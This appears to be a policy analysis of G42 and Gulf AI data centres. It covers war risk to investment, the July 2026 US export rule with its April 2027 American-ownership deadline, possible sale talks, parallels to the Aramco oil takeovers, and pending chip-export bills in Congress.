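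Continued construction is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a data centre costs 100, with 25 for the building and 75 for the equipment, and the war cuts the owner's expected earnings from 110 to 90, in today's money. Nobody would start such a project, but an owner who had already put up the building would still spend 75 to earn 90. G42 could sensibly finish its first buildings even if a new campus no longer made sense.

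An investor can still withhold much of the spending on an AI data centre after the building is finished, because the chips usually arrive last. Equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the cost, according to estimates cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. For the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, that is $5.3 billion to $6.1 billion of the estimated $7.6 billion. The buyer can send the chips to another site that has power until they are delivered, but once they are in Abu Dhabi, the host government can stop them from leaving and Iran can strike them.

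Investors have the most freedom over projects that have not started, such as the other 4 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus. MGX has put more money into its data-centre venture near Paris, and Amazon unveiled a $6 billion campus in Louisiana in the weeks before its September announcement. These investments show that investors have alternatives to the Gulf, but they do not prove that money is leaving the region, because both companies might have made them without the war.

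To win the next round of US investment, a Gulf host may have to make up the difference in returns. In the model, this would cost about $170 million per 100 megawatts in a short war, or nearly $7 billion for 4 gigawatts, rising to about $31 billion in a prolonged war. A host could pay through lower rents, cheaper power or a promise to cover war damage. If G42 built and owned the sites itself, it would bear most of these costs directly.

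## The July 2026 US export rule and G42's ownership deadline

On 10 July 2026, four months after Iran first struck Amazon's data centres, a new US Commerce Department rule made it much easier for certain buyers in the UAE to get American chips. G42, which had waited months for permission to buy a fixed number of chips, could now buy as many as suppliers would sell it, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep this access after that, it has to become a US company or apply again.

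### Who can buy chips without a licence

The department sorts countries into groups that help determine what buyers there can receive without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* removed the UAE from two restrictive groups, D:3 for chemical and biological technology and D:4 for missile technology, and added it to a favoured group, A:5. India, South Korea and European states are in the same group, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

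For most countries, being in A:5 means that buyers need no licence for AI chips. The rules require a US licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, but the department enforces this only for countries in certain restricted groups, including D:4, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or a few other places. The department made an exception for the UAE, where it still enforces the requirement unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

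| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods without a licence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Any other company, including state-owned ones | Only if the department adds it to the list | Only if the department adds it to the list | Not applicable |

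The other sensitive goods include military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. The department was thinking of more ordinary items for the US companies, such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres.

The government's exemption does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or organisations that receive government grants. This matters in the UAE, where companies carry out much of the government's AI policy. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, still needs licences, though the department "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX. Khazna, G42's data-centre builder, is not named on the list either. Its absence may make little difference if Core42 or Oracle receives the chips that go into Khazna's buildings.

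If G42 lost its access, a UAE ministry could still use the exemption for government agencies to buy chips for its own use, with no limit on the number and no end date. It could not pass them to G42 without a licence, because the licence requirement also covers transfers inside the UAE. The ministry would probably need to run the cluster itself or bring in one of the approved US companies.

The department classed the rule as "not significant", a legal category that spared it some procedural steps. It estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950. Those figures are a poor guide to how many chips are involved, because a single approval in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 GB300s.

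### The April 2027 deadline

The most important clause for G42 is a two-line note under its entry on the list. The authorisation for G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027", 270 days after the rule took effect, unless the department gives notice otherwise. Elsewhere in the document, the department says that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their approved status.

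These passages are not quite consistent. The explanation implies that G42 would not need to apply if Americans owned a majority of its shares. But the note makes no exception for that case, so even after such a sale, G42 would have to wait for the department to publish a notice or add it to the list of US companies.

The department also did not define a US company. It describes the eight American firms on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", which refers more to where a company is run than to who owns it. For Chinese companies, it also considers where the ultimate parent is based. If it treated G42 the same way, registering a new subsidiary in Delaware would not be enough.

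A company that wants to join the list asks the department for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and the department has another five days to tell the applicant. G42 would need to apply by about 2 March 2027 to get an answer before the deadline. That may still be too late, because the rule sets no time limit for adding an approved company to the list.

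If the authorisation lapsed, G42 would again need a licence for new chips, as it did in June 2026. It could keep the chips it had, but it would presumably need a licence for replacement trays too, because they contain the same controlled chips.

The threat to let G42's authorisation expire is more believable than a threat to cut off the whole country, because the US companies would keep their access. Under a general cut-off, Nvidia would lose its sales in the UAE and OpenAI would lose future computing power. If only G42 lost access, Nvidia could sell the same chips to Oracle, which could install them in the same building. G42 would still collect rent, but US companies would own each new generation of equipment.

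TNW argues that no operator can finance several gigawatts of data centres with access that it has to keep earning. This is a serious problem for clusters that G42 intends to own, but a smaller one for the Abu Dhabi campus as a whole, because lenders could finance buildings for Microsoft or Oracle, whose access has no end date.

The deadline also gives G42 a reason to buy chips early. Its buildings limit how many it can use, because it already had approval for about half the chips that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need. It could buy more and store them, but they would lose value before they were used.

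### Talks about American ownership

Reports of a possible sale appeared almost at once. On 15 July the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Later that month Just Security wrote that Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors".

In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's summary. A day later, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included an American majority shareholder or a new company set up in the United States, according to TNW's account of the second report. G42 had made no final decision. Its representative told Bloomberg that the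 company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions. G42 does not appear to have announced a sale by early December, four months before the deadline.

G42 could raise billions without selling a majority of its shares. Suppose it is worth 100 and Americans already own 10 of it. (Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake are shareholders, but the total American stake is not public.) If G42 issues new shares, Americans have to invest more than 80 to own over half of the company. If they buy shares from the other existing owners instead, they need to spend only a little over 40. Issuing new shares therefore takes twice as much from investors, but it gives G42 a great deal of money for chips and buildings. When existing owners sell their shares, they receive the money instead of G42.

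The deadline could also lower the price of a controlling stake. Suppose the stake is worth 100 to both sides if G42 keeps its access and 60 if it does not. With only one American bidder, any price between 60 and 100 is better for both sides than no sale, and an equal split of the gain gives 80. Several bidders would push the price towards 100. The Emirati owners therefore need American buyers to compete with one another. They cannot threaten to sell to a Japanese or European company, because that would not meet the condition.

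A new US company might suit them better, because G42 could put only its chip clusters into it and keep its other businesses under Emirati control. The department would have to decide whether this company was American enough, which might depend on who owned it and who appointed its managers.

### The reverse of the oil takeovers

Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages. The United States, which supplies G42's equipment, is now asking the Emirati company to become American-owned. Ownership would move in the opposite direction to the one Vernon described, although the host has already sunk its money.

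The reversal makes sense because, in both cases, the party with the immovable investment faces a demand to share ownership of it. For Aramco's owners that investment was the wells, and for G42 it is the buildings.

The Saudi government both made the demand and did the buying, so it gained the oil revenue as well as control. The US government is making the demand of G42 but would not own any of the company. Private investors would pay for the shares and receive the profits, while the government would gain more legal authority over G42. The investors' interests might diverge from the government's, for example over whether to accept a customer that worried US officials.

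American buyers would also get a less durable asset than Aramco, which came with decades' worth of oil. G42 has ageing chips, long-lived buildings, trained staff and close connections to the Emirati state, and those connections might lose some of their value if the ruling family sold its stake. A sale would be strong evidence of US leverage in 2027, but the buyers would gain far less than Saudi Arabia did when it obtained Aramco in 1980.

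### What American owners could and could not control

Majority American ownership of G42 would give the US government legal tools that it lacks over an Emirati company. The government could demand records from the parent company, fine it, or prosecute its managers in the United States. It would also depend less on G42's voluntary monitoring of its chips, which The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) described in February. American owners could make such monitoring a condition of doing business, even if G42 needed no further licence.

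For G42, the main attraction is more secure access to chips. Even the eight American companies have access only because the Commerce Department named them on a list, which it can change, so TNW goes too far when it writes that ownership "converts a licence into a property right". But American shareholders would have lobbyists, influence in Congress and a reason to complain if the department removed G42.

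The chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could cut off their electricity or stop them from leaving. If the US and Emirati governments quarrelled, American shareholders might be no more able to protect US interests than Aramco's American shareholders were during the 1973 oil embargo. Sheikh Tahnoon could give up his shares and his chairmanship and still be the UAE's national security adviser.

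Selling G42 would bring back the classic obsolescing bargain. As long as Emiratis own the buildings, the host government has little reason to overtax or seize them. Once Americans own them, the host could raise the price of electricity or ask for a larger share of the income, and some of the cost would fall on foreigners who could not move the buildings. The buyers would want protection against this before they paid. If they feared it enough to value the stake at 55 in the earlier example, the Emirati owners would not sell, because they would do better to keep G42 even without easy access to chips.

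American ownership would also give the host more to lose by seizing the cluster, because that would be expropriation of US property. It would do less to discourage smaller demands, such as higher electricity prices, because these are harder to distinguish from ordinary policy.

Iranian missiles would be just as dangerous to G42 under American ownership. The new owners would take on that risk, which is another reason for them to offer a lower price.

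### What the United States gave up

Critics argue that the United States surrendered control of an important resource and got little for it. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. The licences for those shipments also limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those limits do not apply to new chips. The US government would have less visibility and legal authority if someone tried to steal the weights of an American AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model. The UAE made no visible concessions on China or Russia and no new security commitments.

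The rule keeps some controls. Companies on the list still need licences for certain uses and users under a separate part of the export regulations, and the Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE. Emirati state-owned companies as a group did not get the access that G42 and Core42 did, so each would have to apply for it by name. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, dismissed the idea that chip exports to the Gulf open a route to China.

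Until April, the department cannot slow G42's purchases by leaving an application unanswered, as it could in 2025. It would have to amend the list, a public and more hostile step. After April, it can again hold up purchases by doing nothing, because the authorisation expires automatically. But withdrawing permission cannot bring back chips that have already arrived, and any bought under the authorisation would have come without the old licence conditions. Critics are therefore right to worry about the first nine months, although "millions of chips" is unrealistic for that period because G42 lacks the buildings and electricity for them.

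The department justified the change by citing the UAE's role in the US campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), its 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, and its own export controls. It also credited the UAE with more than $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States. The recorded figure for 2023 was $35 billion, so the department was evidently counting most of the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge as money already spent. Al Zeyoudi said in July that the UAE was ahead of schedule on the pledge.

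The UAE's support in the war benefited the United States, but rewarding it afterwards gives the US government less leverage over what the UAE does next. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. That suggests the UAE used the United States' wartime need for its help to get better terms, much as Libya used the tight oil market of 1970.

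The ownership condition is the main concession the United States asked for in return, and a large one. If Americans do buy G42, critics will find it hard to argue that the government got nothing. If the deadline passes without a sale and the department renews the access anyway, the critics will have a much stronger case, and the UAE will have learned that such deadlines can be extended.

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment and doubts that the United States can favour the UAE for long. Humain would gain from the same access. But if the department used the UAE's terms as its model, Saudi Arabia might have to accept an American majority in Humain, which would be awkward because the state's wealth fund launched the company.

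### Chip bills in Congress

The Commerce Department may soon have less freedom to make such bargains. In early December 2026, three bills on chip exports were close to becoming part of the annual defence act. They mainly target China but would also affect Gulf hosts.

| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on a Gulf host |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for some other sales | Fewer Chinese customers for its data centres |
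| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Monitoring that the Commerce Department could not trade away |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines for China, and presses allies to do the same | Weaker Chinese chips to turn to |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the annual defence act. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders of both chambers needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) says he had not signalled support before. Congress has passed the defence act every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law if they are included. As of 4 December, the act's text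 was expected within days, and none of the three bills was law.

The bills have wide support in Congress. American Compass, a conservative think tank, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. But Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three bills. Nvidia had helped remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence act, and Senator Jim Banks accused it of spending $5 million on that campaign.

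Lawfare describes the AI Overwatch Act as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wants Congress to review chip exports the way it reviews arms sales. A summary on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes the July version as aimed at "countries of concern" like China. If the final text keeps that scope, Congress would gain no direct veto over chip exports to the UAE. Even a broader power to block licences would not affect G42 while it needs no licence, but it could after April.

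The limits on remote access would restore part of what critics say the July rule removed. G42 would also lose some possible customers, though it had already promised to give up much of its business with China. Location tracking would change less than it seems to, because Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can support US government audits.

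Although the MATCH Act does not mention the Gulf, it would affect the region by restricting China's access to the foreign machines it needs to make more and better AI chips. If the restrictions work, a Gulf government's threat to turn to Huawei becomes weaker. The Act would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line, so its effect depends partly on two countries that have no share in the Gulf deals.

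### After a change of government

The July rule binds later presidents much less than an act of Congress, which would bind them until Congress changed it. The department issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, under a law that exempts export controls from the usual procedure. A later administration could use the same law to remove the UAE from A:5 or delete G42 from the list. It could also make buyers in more countries apply for licences just by changing its guidance, because the worldwide requirement is still in the regulations.

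The Trump administration will still be in office in April 2027, so it can decide what to do about the deadline. The next president takes office in January 2029. Just Security says the rule may be vulnerable if control of the government changes, partly because of its association with the Trump family's business interests. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Democrats brought up the purchase of 49% of the family's cryptocurrency company by a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. Jacob Helberg of the State Department rejected the suggestion that this had bought access to chips, saying the United States wanted to export them anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But a new administration could change the rule simply because it disagreed with the policy, without proof of wrongdoing.

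If G42 has American owners by then, they would probably oppose a reversal, as would US companies with data centres in the UAE if the reversal threatened their own access. But allies chosen to influence one government may have little influence over the next, as Kennecott found in Chile.

The timing could be bad for G42 even if the new president were undecided. At a 40% rate of decline, chips delivered in April 2027 would have lost about half of their earning power by January 2029. G42 would then be looking for replacements just as new officials began to review its access.
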